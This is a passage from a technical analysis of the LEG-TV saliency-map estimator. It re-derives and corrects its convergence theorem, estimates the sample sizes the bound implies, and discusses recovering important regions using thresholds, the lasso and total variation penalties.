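where ‖D⁺‖₁ is the largest sum of absolute values in any column of D⁺. If γ̃ is the LEG-TV estimate, Theorem 1 says that, with probability 1 − ε,

$$\left\|\gamma^*-\tilde\gamma-m\mathbf 1\right\|_{\mathrm{Fr}}^2\;\le\;\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\frac{C_p}{C_d}\sqrt{\frac{s\log(p_1p_2/\epsilon)}{n}},\qquad C_p=4\sqrt{2\|D^+\|_1}.$$

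The left-hand side is the sum of squared errors over all pixels, after adding a constant m to every score of the estimate. The estimated map has the right shape up to an error that shrinks as the number of model evaluations grows and is smaller if the true map has few jumps. The main text describes m as the average of the true LEG, but in the proof m is the average of the true LEG minus the average of the estimate. These are equal only if the estimate averages zero.

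### How the proof works

The proof follows Fan's general argument and begins with the sampling error. Each entry of D⁺ᵀ(b̂ − Σγ*) is an average of n independent terms minus its expectation. A concentration inequality, which bounds the probability that an average is far from its expectation, limits the probability that a given entry exceeds L. Adding these probabilities over the entries limits the probability that at least one entry exceeds L. So the true LEG satisfies the constraint with high probability, and the rest of the proof assumes that it does.

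Since γ̃ has the smallest total variation of all the maps that satisfy the constraint, and γ* is one of those maps, ‖Dγ̃‖₁ ≤ ‖Dγ*‖₁. Let Δ = D(γ̃ − γ*) be the error in the differences. Outside S the true differences are zero, so

$$\|D\gamma^*\|_1\ge\|D\gamma^*+\Delta\|_1\ge\|D\gamma^*\|_1-\|\Delta_S\|_1+\|\Delta_{S^c}\|_1.$$

Cancelling the common term leaves the cone inequality,

$$\|\Delta_{S^c}\|_1\le\|\Delta_S\|_1.$$

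The total error at pairs where the true map is flat is at most the total error at its s jumps. LEG-TV therefore cannot add a large amount of spurious variation to the rest of the image. It also follows that ‖Δ‖₁ ≤ 2‖Δ_S‖₁ ≤ 2√s‖Δ‖₂, so this bound depends on the number of jumps rather than the number of pixels.

The same inequality appears in the theory of regression with many variables. *Restricted Eigenvalue Conditions on Subgaussian Random Matrices* (2009) gives it for the Dantzig selector, a regression method that also minimises a sum of absolute values under a constraint. For the lasso, which penalises that sum without the constraint, the bound is three times as large.

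Next, the proof turns a small misfit into a small error. Both maps satisfy the constraint, so their transformed residuals differ by at most 2L in every entry. If D⁺ᵀΣD⁺Δ is the difference between those residuals, then

$$\kappa\|\Delta\|_2^2\;\le\;\Delta^{\top}D^{+\top}\Sigma D^{+}\Delta\;\le\;2L\|\Delta\|_1\;\le\;4L\sqrt{s}\,\|\Delta\|_2.$$

The first inequality follows from the definition of κ. The second is Hölder's inequality, which bounds a sum of products by the largest absolute value in one list times the sum of the absolute values in the other. Dividing by κ‖Δ‖₂ gives ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ 4L√s/κ.

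This step needs κ because two very different maps could otherwise fit the data almost equally well. Luo and colleagues adapted the condition from Bickel, Ritov and Tsybakov, who introduced restricted eigenvalue conditions in *Simultaneous analysis of Lasso and Dantzig selector* (2008). A restricted eigenvalue is a minimum over only the directions that satisfy the cone inequality, so it can be much larger than the ordinary smallest eigenvalue, which is a minimum over all directions.

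Finally, the proof returns from differences to pixels. D sends only flat maps to zero. Once m has removed the average of the error, the remaining error e satisfies ‖De‖₂ ≥ C_d‖e‖₂, and De has the same size as Δ. Therefore

$$\left\|\gamma^*-\tilde\gamma-m\mathbf 1\right\|_{\mathrm{Fr}}\;\le\;\frac{4L\sqrt{s}}{\kappa\,C_d}.$$

### Squared or unsquared error

With the printed value of L, the right-hand side of this last inequality matches that of Theorem 1, but the theorem has the squared norm on the left. Luo and colleagues also derive a bound on the unsquared norm of the differences. They then convert it to a bound on the pixels using ‖De‖₂² ≥ C_d‖e‖₂², where C_d should be squared if it is a singular value. With that correction, the derivation gives the constants printed in the theorem, but it bounds the unsquared error. Fan also ends with a bound on the unsquared norm, so the exponent in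 Theorem 1 is probably a misprint.

The two versions imply different convergence rates. If the right-hand side is 0.01, the unsquared version limits the error of the map to 0.01, but the squared version limits it only to 0.1. Halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many evaluations under the unsquared version and sixteen times as many under the squared one. The unsquared bound implies the squared bound whenever the right-hand side is at most 1, so for large n the printed theorem is still true but weaker than it could be.

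### The norm of D⁺ in the concentration step

The discrepancy in the concentration step matters more, because it may make the printed rate too optimistic. Luo and colleagues rescale the images so that no perturbation exceeds 1, and the terms in each average are then at most c = 2‖D⁺‖₁ in absolute value. For n independent terms between −c and c, the standard inequality is

$$\Pr\left(|\text{average}-\text{expectation}|\ge L\right)\le2\exp\left(-\frac{nL^2}{2c^2}\right)=2\exp\left(-\frac{nL^2}{8\|D^+\|_1^2}\right).$$

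The supplement has 2‖D⁺‖₁ in the denominator, without the square. A change of units shows that this denominator cannot follow from the bound on the terms alone. If every term in the average doubles, L and c also double, and the probability should stay the same. L²/c² does stay the same, but L²/c doubles.

The supplement also adds up the probabilities over p₁p₂ entries, although the constraint has q entries, nearly twice as many for a large image. This only changes a logarithm. With both corrections, the threshold becomes

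$$L=\|D^+\|_1\sqrt{\frac{8\log(2q/\epsilon)}{n}}.$$

The norm of D⁺ is now outside the square root. In the 2 × 2 example, ‖D⁺‖₁ happens to be 1, so the error would go unnoticed. According to Luo and colleagues, the constant C_p grows like (p₁p₂)^(1/4), so ‖D⁺‖₁ grows like (p₁p₂)^(1/2). The corrected error bound therefore has an extra factor of about (p₁p₂)^(1/4), ignoring constants. The table compares the two results for a fixed κ.

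| | Printed theorem | Repaired proof |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity in the bound | Squared error | Error |
| Fall in the guaranteed error as n grows | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/2) |
| Power of ‖D⁺‖₁ on the right-hand side | 1/2 | 1 |

There may be a better repair for the noise that Luo and colleagues use. Their noise is normally distributed and therefore unbounded, so the assumption that perturbations never exceed 1 does not strictly hold. For normal noise, the standard deviation of each entry of D⁺ᵀz can replace its largest possible value. Let τ be the largest of these standard deviations. Each term in the average is then a bounded number times a normal variable, and standard tail bounds give a threshold of order Bτ√(log(q/ε)/n).

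In *Optimal rates for total variation denoising*, Hütter and Rigollet (2016) studied the same matrix D for removing normal noise from images. If the noise has standard deviation σ and is independent across pixels, τ is σ times the largest Euclidean norm of any column of D⁺. They prove that on a square image this norm grows no faster than √(log p), far slower than ‖D⁺‖₁. Their bound on the transformed noise also has the column norm outside the square root, as in the repaired argument. With independent normal noise, the threshold may therefore depend even less on image size than in the printed formula, though the printed argument does not establish this. The final error also depends on κ and C_d, and the eigenvalues Hütter and Rigollet give imply C_d is only about π/N for an N × N image.

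### A missing condition on the noise

The proof has another gap, which can make the theorem false. The step that introduces κ replaces the error γ̃ − γ* with D⁺Δ, the same error with its average removed, but the constraint applies to the original error. The two agree inside the constraint only if Σ turns a flat map into another flat map, so all its rows must have the same sum. Luo and colleagues state this condition when they discuss L = 0, and note that both independent noise and their recommended noise satisfy it, but Theorem 1 does not include it.

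A two-pixel image shows that the condition is necessary. Let the noise be independent, with variance 1 on the first pixel and 4 on the second, and let the classifier depend only on the first pixel. The true LEG is (γ₁, 0) for some non-zero γ₁. The constraint of LEG-TV is

$$\tfrac12\left|(\hat b_1-g_1)-(\hat b_2-4g_2)\right|\le L.$$

The flat map with g₁ = g₂ = (b̂₂ − b̂₁)/3 makes the left-hand side zero for any data. Its total variation is also zero, the minimum possible, so LEG-TV returns a flat map for every n, although the true scores differ. Assumption 1 holds in this example, with κ = 1.25, so the assumptions as printed do not guarantee convergence. Independent noise with the same variance on every pixel avoids the problem.

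The paper also gives U₂ one column too few, though this error affects only the notation. U₂ should have (p₁ − 1)(p₂ − 1) columns, one for each independent loop in the grid. For a 2 × 2 image, the paper's count is zero, but the grid has one loop.

### Convergence after the repairs

If the rows of Σ have equal sums, the repaired argument proves consistency for a fixed image size. With ε = 1/n in the corrected formula for L, the true LEG violates the constraint with probability at most 1/n, and L still goes to zero because log(n)/n does. The bound 4L√s/(κC_d) also goes to zero, since s, κ and C_d do not depend on n. The same argument works for normal noise with the threshold based on τ. Adding the average from the plain estimate gives convergence to the LEG itself, not just to its shape.

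For a fixed image, Assumption 1 adds no restriction. Every Δ in the definition of κ comes from an actual map, and the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD is below 8 on any rectangular grid, so κ is at least λ_min(Σ)/8. This bound is positive whenever the noise varies in every direction. The size of κ still affects how many evaluations the analyst needs.

This consistency result is a modest one, because the plain average is also consistent and proving that takes only a few lines. The reason to prefer LEG-TV is that it is supposed to need fewer evaluations for large images with few jumps. That advantage depends on how the bound grows with p, which is the part of the theorem affected by the error in the concentration step. The cone inequality still holds, so the number of jumps still enters the bound as √s, but the paper's claim that about s(p₁p₂)^(1/2) evaluations are enough does not follow from the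 proof as printed.

### The threshold used in practice

The theorem also does not cover the version of LEG-TV used in the paper's experiments. Luo and colleagues found that the theoretical value of L often made the estimates too conservative, so they set L to 0.1 or 0.3 times L_max, the smallest threshold at which a map of zeros solves the program. As n grows, b̂ approaches Σγ*, and L_max approaches the largest entry of D⁺ᵀΣγ* in absolute value. Unless the true map is flat, this limit is not zero, so L does not shrink to zero.

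In the 2 × 2 example, L_max approaches 0.1. With unlimited evaluations, the estimated jump between the rows is 0.18 if L is 0.1 times L_max, and 0.14 if L is 0.3 times L_max. The true jump is 0.2, so LEG-TV with these settings is inconsistent for the LEG, although it recovers the map's shape here. An analyst could restore consistency by lowering L/L_max as n grows, slowly enough for the true LEG to stay in the confidence set.

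The software may also treat the average differently from the theory. Luo and colleagues report that LEG-TV had almost no mean shift in their experiments, which the program as printed cannot guarantee. *LEG (Linearly Estimated Gradient)*, a documentation page for the code, describes an option to pad the image border with zeros when constructing D. If this means that D also compares the border pixels with zero, a nonzero flat map no longer has zero total variation, and the program can determine the average. That would explain the missing shift, but D would then differ from the matrix in the proof.

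## The assumptions behind the proof and the sample sizes it implies

The repaired proof assumes a bounded output, suitable noise and a positive κ, and image classifiers with normal noise meet these conditions closely enough. The error bound is small only if the true map also has few jumps, and the evidence that it does is weak. With all its constants filled in, the bound is too loose to be useful at 6,000 evaluations, the number Luo and colleagues used in their main comparison.

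### Bounded output, normal noise and linearity

A class probability lies between 0 and 1, so it always satisfies the first assumption. Logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, have no fixed limits. Many researchers' saliency maps explain logits, including those in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026), and the constants in Theorem 1 do not apply to these maps. Probabilities are less useful when a network is almost certain of its answer, because small perturbations barely change the probability and the LEG is close to zero everywhere.

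Normal noise violates the proof's limit of 1 on the perturbations, but this is harmless in practice. Luo and colleagues set σ to about 0.02, which gives each pixel a standard deviation of about 0.04 under their recommended scheme, so a perturbation of 1 would be 25 standard deviations from the mean. The resulting bound is loose, though, because the proof allows for perturbations far larger than any that occur.

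The plain average does not need bounded noise. *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* proves that the expectation of the plain average is the average gradient over the noisy copies if the output times the noise density goes to zero far from the image. Any bounded output satisfies this condition when the noise is normal.

Pixels cannot be darker than black or brighter than white, so clipping can distort the noise. For their MNIST examples, Luo and colleagues shrank the range of pixel intensities by 20% to leave room for the noise, so the resulting map explains the prediction for a lower-contrast copy of the digit.

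The proof does not require the model to be locally linear, because the LEG is the best linear fit and exists however poor that fit is. For example, if the output depends on a pixel only through the square of its change, normal noise gives that pixel a LEG of zero, and the estimators correctly converge to zero. An analyst can check the fit by dividing γᵀΣγ, the variation that the linear function explains, by E[y²], the total variation. A ratio near 1 means that the linear function describes the model well under that noise.

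### Noise that makes κ equal to σ²

A small κ weakens the bound, so Luo and colleagues designed their noise to make κ large. Its covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma=\sigma^2\left(D^{\top}D+\frac1p\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}\right).$$

With this choice, D⁺ᵀΣD⁺ multiplies the differences of any actual map by σ², so κ = σ² regardless of where the jumps are.

The diagonal of DᵀD holds each pixel's number of neighbours, and every neighbouring pair has an entry of −1. A pixel away from the border therefore has a variance of about 4σ² and a correlation of about −0.25 with each of its four neighbours. Its correlation with all other pixels is nearly zero, although the paper calls the noise "highly correlated". When one pixel brightens, its neighbours tend to darken, which produces the checkerboard pattern that Luo and colleagues describe in their noise samples. On a 28 × 28 grid, the standard deviation of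 the noise is 2.8σ along a full checkerboard pattern, but only 0.11σ along the smoothest wave across the image.

Comparing this scheme with independent noise of variance σ² would be unfair, because the correlated noise has an average variance of 3.86σ² per pixel on this grid. Independent noise with that variance has a κ of at least 0.48σ², since the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD is just under 8. At equal variance, the correlated scheme raises κ by a factor of about two at most and makes the sampling error in the constraint about 1.8 times smaller for a typical pair of neighbours. However, the guaranteed error of the plain average becomes 1.8 times larger, and Luo and colleagues recommend independent noise for that estimator.

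The scheme also changes the estimand. Suppose the change in output is z₁z₂², where z₁ and z₂ are the perturbations of two neighbouring pixels, each with variance 1. With independent noise, the LEG is (1, 0). With a correlation of −0.25, it is (1, −0.5), so the second pixel's score changes from zero to evidence against the class. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) describes a similar effect in real networks. Taking gradients under Gaussian noise filters out some spatial frequencies and keeps others, and different noise settings gave visibly different maps for the same photographs.

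Luo and colleagues acknowledge the change and remark that some estimands need fewer samples than others, but that is a weak reason to choose an estimand. A user who wants to know how a classifier responds to a change in lighting needs perturbations that change neighbouring pixels in the same direction, and this noise mostly changes them in different directions.

### Do true maps have few jumps?

In a trained network, two neighbouring scores are almost never exactly equal unless the output depends on neither pixel. In the theorem, every difference between neighbours counts as a jump, however small, so the number of jumps, s, is close to its maximum, which is 1,512 for a 28 × 28 map. A version that allowed for small jumps would still require the true map to be close to a map with few jumps.

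For normal noise, the LEG is an average of gradients, so measurements of gradients are relevant. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) showed that gradients in deep networks can resemble white noise. In plain networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, the correlation between gradients at two different inputs halves with every layer. This does not settle the question, because the paper compared gradients across inputs rather than across the pixels of one map, and its theory covers only untrained networks.

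*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) measured variation within saliency maps by averaging their spatial frequencies over 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, for three network architectures. Maps based on gradients had much more fine-scale variation than maps based on masking. In a standard convolutional network, a checkerboard pattern appeared in the gradient after max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block. An untrained network showed a similar trend, so much of the pattern comes from the architecture rather than training.

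*Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives a small example of another cause, which is filters that move across the image two pixels at a time. A 2 × 2 filter with three weights of 1 and one of −1, applied this way to a 16 × 16 image, produces a gradient of −1 at one pixel in four and 1 elsewhere, so 240 of the 480 pairs of neighbouring pixels have different values. The function is linear, so its LEG equals its gradient for every choice of noise, and averaging over noisy copies of the image cannot remove the pattern.

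Larger features can remove this alternating pattern. In their ImageNet experiments, Luo and colleagues treated each 8 × 8 patch of pixels as one feature, which turns a 224 × 224 image into a 28 × 28 grid. If all pixels in a patch receive the same perturbation, the patch's slope in a linear model is the sum of its pixels' slopes, so alternating patterns largely cancel. In the filter example, every 2 × 2 block would score 2 and the map would have no jumps. The assumption is therefore more plausible for patch maps than for pixel maps.

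Researchers disagree about whether the fine detail is meaningful or noise. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained networks that differed only in how smooth their ReLU units were. Networks with sharper units had gradients with more fine-scale variation, and they argue that this variation reflects what the network relies on. Muzellec and colleagues regard it as noise, because removing it from the gradient hardly worsened a linear prediction of how the output would change. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) had already listed both views among its competing hypotheses.

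If Muzellec and colleagues are right, a smooth map can describe the model about as well as the exact one, and penalising total variation loses little. But their result may not extend to the correlated noise, which consists mostly of fine texture that a smoothed gradient is insensitive to. A very smooth map can also have many jumps. For example, one that rises steadily from left to right jumps between every horizontal pair of adjacent pixels.

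The answer also depends on how the network is trained. Bhusal and colleagues measured how concentrated gradient maps are with the Gini index, which is 0 for an evenly spread map and close to 1 when a few pixels hold nearly all the score. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it, raised the index from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the index rose only from 0.51 to 0.53, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 96.3% to 70.8%. A map with few non-zero pixels has few jumps, so adversarial training can help, but not reliably. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) offers a theory of the effect for two-layer networks, though it uses a related penalty rather than the original form of adversarial training.

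Luo and colleagues report that, despite the penalty, the highest-scoring pixels in LEG-TV maps tended to form separate regions. This is only mild evidence against the assumption, because a map with several compact regions can still have few jumps, and keeping only the top 10% of pixels in a smooth map can also leave scattered pieces.

### A defence of total variation that does not need few jumps

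Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, justify the penalty differently. They require a saliency method to produce a map for every label. They keep only the highest-ranked pixels, grey out the rest, and average the network's probability for the label over different numbers of kept pixels. A method is complete if this average is not far below the network's original probability for the label, and sound if it is not far above.

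Soundness matters because someone who searches freely for pixels can often make the network support a label it had rejected. For one photograph, the network gave "desktop computer" a probability of 0.13. A mask found with a weak total-variation penalty raised the average probability to 0.29, while one found with a penalty ten times stronger gave 0.15. Over 1,000 ImageNette images, the stronger penalty raised the soundness score from 0.65 to 0.84, where 1 is best, and lowered completeness only from 0.87 to 0.84. Soundness alone is of little value, since a map of random numbers scored 0.69.

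Gupta and colleagues also prove a result for linear classifiers, whose score is a sum of contributions from the features. Even when the full score is positive, a mask that keeps only negative contributions can justify the wrong label. But if the features are in random order and the mask must be one unbroken run, a long enough run behaves like a random sample, and its sum has the same sign as the full score with high probability. The required length grows with the logarithm of the number of features.

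Because the order is random, the benefit comes from restricting the choice of pixels, not from any structure in the image, so the argument holds even when the true map has many jumps. But the argument applies to masks that an optimiser searches for to support a label, whereas LEG-TV estimates slopes. Where the true neighbouring slopes differ, the penalty still biases the estimate.

### A worked sample size

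Suppose a 10 × 10 region of a 28 × 28 map lies away from the border, its pixels all have the same score, and all other scores are zero. The region has ten jumps on each side, so s = 40. Ignoring logarithms, the paper's rule of about s√(p₁p₂) evaluations gives 40 × 28 = 1,120, so 6,000 evaluations are more than enough by that rule.

The rule that the number of evaluations should grow like s(p₁p₂)^(1/2) treats C_d, the smallest positive singular value of D, as a constant. But C_d shrinks as the grid grows. On an N × N grid it is 2 sin(π/(2N)), or roughly π/N, which gives 0.112 for N = 28 and 0.014 for N = 224. The number of evaluations needed to keep the printed bound fixed therefore grows like s(p₁p₂)^(3/2).

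The paper does not evaluate the full bound. The figures below are original arithmetic based on its formulas and the repairs already described, for a class probability, σ = 0.02 and 95% confidence. The correlated noise gives κ = 0.0004. The norm ‖D⁺‖₁ is at least 14, half the width of the grid, so C_p is at least 21.2. The right-hand side of Theorem 1 is then at least

$$\frac{1}{0.0004}\times\frac{21.2}{0.112}\times\sqrt{\frac{40\,\log(784/0.05)}{6000}}\approx120{,}000.$$

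The printed theorem applies this to the squared error, so the error itself is at most 346.

That number can be compared with the error of a flat map, which an analyst can make without running the network. The linear fit cannot explain more variation than the output has, so γᵀΣγ ≤ E[y²] ≤ 1. This limits the region's score to 6.9 and the error of a flat map to 64, once the average is set aside.

| Estimate, with correlated noise | Guaranteed error at n = 6,000 | Evaluations needed to guarantee less than 64 |
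|---|---|---|
| LEG-TV, printed theorem | 346 | 5.0 million |
| LEG-TV, repaired for normal noise | 1,370 | 2.7 million |
| Plain average | 75 | 8,000 |

The repaired guarantee is higher at small n but falls faster as n grows. Neither LEG-TV guarantee is informative at 6,000 evaluations, and both assume that s is 40. The plain average also just misses the threshold at 95% confidence, but its root-mean-square error is at most 17.

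These are worst-case bounds, so they do not show that LEG-TV is less accurate than the plain average, but the paper's experiments show no clear advantage for it either. Luo and colleagues masked 500 ImageNet images, starting with the most important parts of each, and measured how much they had to mask to change the prediction. The results for the two estimators differed by about one standard error or less under all four ways of masking.

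### The gain over the plain average

As printed, the theorem does not support the claimed gain on large images. The plain average needs a number of evaluations proportional to p when the noise is independent, while the printed bound gives s·p^(3/2). The repaired bound for normal noise gives about s·p log p, which is still more than the plain average needs.

Much of the loss comes from the last step of the proof, which divides by C_d to get from differences back to pixels. For independent noise with variance v, a shorter argument avoids it. Let e be the error of the map after removing its average. The constraint and the cone inequality give

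$$v\|e\|_2^2\;\le\;2L\|De\|_1\;\le\;4L\sqrt{s}\,\|De\|_2\;\le\;4L\sqrt{8s}\,\|e\|_2,$$

where the last step holds because no eigenvalue of DᵀD exceeds 8. Dividing by v‖e‖₂ leaves an error of at most 4L√(8s)/v, with no C_d.

The threshold L for normal noise depends on the largest column norm of D⁺, which Hütter and Rigollet bound by a multiple of √(log p) on a square grid. For a one-dimensional signal, this norm grows like √p, so the argument depends on the two-dimensional layout. On the grid, the number of evaluations grows like s(log p)², which is far smaller than p for a compact region in a large image. The argument assumes noise that varies equally in every direction, so it does not cover the correlated scheme that Luo and colleagues recommend.

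The constants are still large. In the 28 × 28 example with independent noise of standard deviation 0.02, LEG-TV needs about 370,000 evaluations to guarantee a smaller error than a flat map, compared with 18,000 for the plain average. On a 224 × 224 map with the same 10 × 10 region, LEG-TV needs about a third fewer evaluations than the plain average for the same guarantee. If the region grows with the image to 80 × 80 pixels, s rises to 320 and LEG-TV needs about five times as many evaluations as the plain average.

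## Recovering the important region, and controlling false discoveries

The bounds so far limit the total error of a saliency map, but a user who wants a list of the pixels that matter needs a different guarantee. Region recovery means that the list exactly or nearly matches the non-zero pixels of the estimand. False discovery control means that, on average, at most a chosen share of the listed pixels are wrong. A small total error ensures neither, and false discovery control does not ensure region recovery, because an empty list contains no false discoveries but misses the whole region. Luo and colleagues say they establish conditions for identifying the significant pixels with high probability, but Theorem 1 bounds only the total error.

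### Total error and largest error

Suppose every cell of a 28 × 28 map has a true score of 0.5 or 0, and the user lists the cells whose estimated score exceeds 0.25. A cell is misclassified only if its estimate is off by at least 0.25, which adds at least 0.0625 to the squared error. A Euclidean error of 3 is a squared error of 9, which allows up to 9/0.0625 = 144 misclassified cells. If the important region is a 10 × 10 block, the list could miss the entire block and include 44 background cells instead. The root-mean-square error per cell would be only 0.11, so the map would look accurate by that measure.

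If every estimate is off by less than 0.25, the list is exactly right. More generally, suppose the important scores are at least β in size and all others are zero. Thresholding at β/2 then recovers the region if the largest error is below β/2. If the Euclidean error is E, up to 4E²/β² cells can be wrong. The minimum size β is essential because no fixed number of evaluations can separate arbitrarily small scores from zero.

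The largest error never exceeds the Euclidean error, so for a fixed image the repaired theorem implies region recovery in the limit, once the user corrects the average and applies a threshold. But this requires many evaluations. In the earlier example with independent noise of standard deviation 0.02, LEG-TV needed about 370,000 evaluations to guarantee an error below 47, that of a flat map. The score of a 10 × 10 region in that example can be at most 5, so exact recovery requires an error below 2.5. Since the bound falls like 1/√n, that takes about 350 times as many evaluations, or roughly 130 million.

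The plain average does far better by this standard because its error at each pixel is easy to bound. The standard error of each score is at most 50/√n. If the errors are roughly normal, all 784 are below four standard errors with 95% probability, so 6,400 evaluations are enough. A weaker signal does not necessarily require more evaluations, because the sampling error shrinks along with the variation in the output. If the output is close to linear under the noise, the average needs about 64 evaluations for each important pixel. If the linear function explains only a quarter of the variation, it needs about four times as many.

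In a trained network, almost no pixel has a LEG of exactly zero, so the non-zero pixels cover nearly the whole image. A useful definition of the region needs a gap between the important scores and the rest. For example, if the important scores are at least 0.5 and the others at most 0.1, a threshold of 0.3 on the estimated scores separates them as long as every estimate is off by less than 0.2. If many true scores lie between 0.1 and 0.5, the image has no well-defined region to recover.

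### The zero level

Thresholding also requires knowing where zero is, but LEG-TV determines a map only up to an added constant. Luo and colleagues take absolute values of the estimates and sum them over the colour channels, so a wrong constant can lead to the wrong region being selected. Suppose the true score is 0.5 on half of a grey image and 0 on the other half, and the estimate has the right shape but averages zero. The estimated scores are then 0.25 and −0.25, and taking absolute values makes the region indistinguishable from the background. If the region instead covers three quarters of the image, it gets 0.125 and the background gets 0.375, so the background ranks higher. Adding back the average from the plain estimate before taking absolute values prevents this.

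An unknown positive scale does less harm because it leaves zeros at zero. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *Auditing Multi-Proxy Explanations of Web User Preferences* to study which features drive a user's preference. They can't observe the preference itself, so they model proxies for it, such as ratings and purchases. Each proxy's Shapley values equal the preference's Shapley values multiplied by a positive scale, plus contamination specific to that proxy.

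If fewer than half of the proxies are contaminated for a given feature, the median across proxies shows whether the feature's true score is zero and, if not, its sign, even when the scales are unknown. If half or more may be contaminated, two different preferences can produce identical data, so no method can always recover the score. At most two of five proxies can therefore be contaminated, or one of four. A larger sample does not relax this limit, because it is a condition for identifiability.

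When analysts can only put an upper limit on the contamination, Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting the range of scores compatible with the data and not assigning a sign if that range includes zero. In their Amazon data, the range rarely justified assigning one. They also caution that the recovered features are those with non-zero scores in the chosen estimand, and the underlying function may depend on other features too.

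### The irrepresentable condition

The lasso, which fits a linear function while penalising the sum of the absolute coefficients, produces a list without any threshold because it sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Whether the list is correct depends on how the features are correlated. Let S be the set of features with non-zero true coefficients γ_S, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the features. The irrepresentable condition is

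$$\left\|\Sigma_{S^cS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(\gamma_S)\right\|_\infty\le 1.$$

To check this condition, an analyst predicts each irrelevant feature from the relevant ones by linear regression, multiplies each regression coefficient by the sign of the corresponding entry of γ_S, and adds the products. The condition holds if no sum exceeds 1 in absolute value. *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* (Zhao and Yu, 2006) showed that a condition of this kind is almost necessary and sufficient for the lasso to select the right features as the sample grows. According to *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009), a version that keeps every sum below some constant less than 1 is sufficient but can be restrictive when there are many features.

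A small example shows how the lasso can fail. Let the output be x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent with variance 1. A third feature, also with variance 1, has no effect on the output but has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. The sum for x₃ is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the condition fails. With unlimited data and a small penalty λ on half the mean squared error, the lasso estimate is

$$(1-1.43\lambda,\;\;1-1.43\lambda,\;\;0.71\lambda).$$

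As λ goes to zero, the estimate converges to the true coefficients (1, 1, 0), but x₃ stays on the list for every positive λ. More generally, *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) proves that the lasso's total error can go to zero even when the irrepresentable condition fails. A threshold can then remove the small false coefficients. *On the sign recovery by LASSO* (2018) analyses both the ordinary lasso and thresholded versions.

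In saliency estimation, the analyst chooses the perturbations and can make them independent. All the sums are then zero in the population, and the condition holds. The correlated noise that Luo and colleagues recommend would violate the condition. For a 10 × 10 region of equal scores away from the border of a 28 × 28 map, the sum under this noise averages −1.14 over the 40 background pixels that touch the region, so a lasso fitted to those perturbations could not recover the region exactly. This is not evidence against LEG-TV, which penalises differences between pixels rather than the scores themselves.

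In *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, Wainwright (2006) found that, for large problems with independent normal features, the lasso needs about 2k log(p − k) samples to recover the k relevant features out of p. It succeeds with high probability above that threshold and fails with high probability below it. For 25 important pixels out of 784, the threshold is about 330 evaluations, compared with about 1,600 for the plain average, because the lasso accounts for variation caused by the other important pixels, which the plain average treats as noise. The result assumes a linear function with independent errors, which a network only approximates.

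### Boundaries under a total variation penalty

A total variation penalty sets differences between neighbours to zero, so the equivalent of a correct list is a correct set of boundaries. Exact recovery can fail even for simple maps. For example, the true scores in a row of pixels might rise in two steps, from 0 to 1 and then from 1 to 2. Any sequence that rises from 0 to 2 without falling has a total variation of 2, however many steps it takes. The penalty therefore doesn't discourage extra upward jumps in the stretch where the true score is 1, and the estimate follows the noise there.

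A saliency map with a strong core and a weaker rim has a staircase shape, with the rim as the middle step. Suppose this step has m pixels with independent and identically distributed errors, and the penalty is small enough to preserve both true jumps. The estimate can be flat across the step only if the running sum of the errors, measured from their average, stays on a given side of zero. Exactly one of the m cyclic reorderings of the errors keeps it there, so the estimate is flat with probability at most 1/m. With ten pixels, there is at least a 90% chance of a false boundary, however small the errors are.

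But the false jumps are only about as high as the noise, so approximate recovery is still possible. If the estimate has no jump within d pixels of a true jump of height h, it is constant across 2d pixels, while the truth takes one value on the first d and another on the last d. This adds at least dh²/2 to the squared error. If a row has a squared error of 0.5 and a true jump of height 0.5, the estimate must therefore jump within about four pixels of the true jump.

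*Approximate Recovery in Changepoint Problems, from $\ell_2$ Estimation Error Rates* (2016) converts known error rates into distance bounds of this kind, including one for two-dimensional grids. It also post-processes the estimate, and the resulting guarantee is comparable to the best known if the number of true jumps stays fixed as a one-dimensional signal grows. *Element-wise estimation error of a total variation regularized estimator* (2019) bounds the error of every element, not just the total error, and shows that a simple screening of the estimate finds the approximate locations of all the jumps.

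For images, Hütter and Rigollet prove that the mean squared error of total variation denoising is of the order of the true map's total variation divided by the number of pixels, up to logarithms and the noise level. In an N × N image, a square region of side N/4 has perimeter N, so the total squared error is proportional to N. Thresholding can therefore misplace a number of pixels proportional to N, about as many as lie in a narrow strip along the boundary. The share of misplaced pixels goes to zero as the image grows, but the bound does not guarantee that any part of the boundary is exact.

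Blurring the plain estimate is simpler to compute, but blurring is a linear smoother. *Total Variation Classes Beyond 1d* (Sadhanala, 2016) shows that total variation denoising achieves the best possible error rate over all maps with limited total variation, and that no linear smoother does. These results assume that an image is observed with independent noise. Under independent perturbations, the plain estimate of the LEG resembles such an image, but its errors are not exactly independent, so the results do not directly prove that LEG-TV finds the boundaries.

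### Testing a region by replacing it

Hypothesis tests limit false reports without first estimating a whole map. The analyst takes as the null hypothesis that a region is unimportant and computes a p-value, which falls below any level α with probability at most α if the null hypothesis is true. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2019) defines importance by comparing the model's output on the real image with its output on copies in which a generative model has refilled the region to fit its surroundings. The null hypothesis is that the output on the real image tends to be no larger than on the copies.

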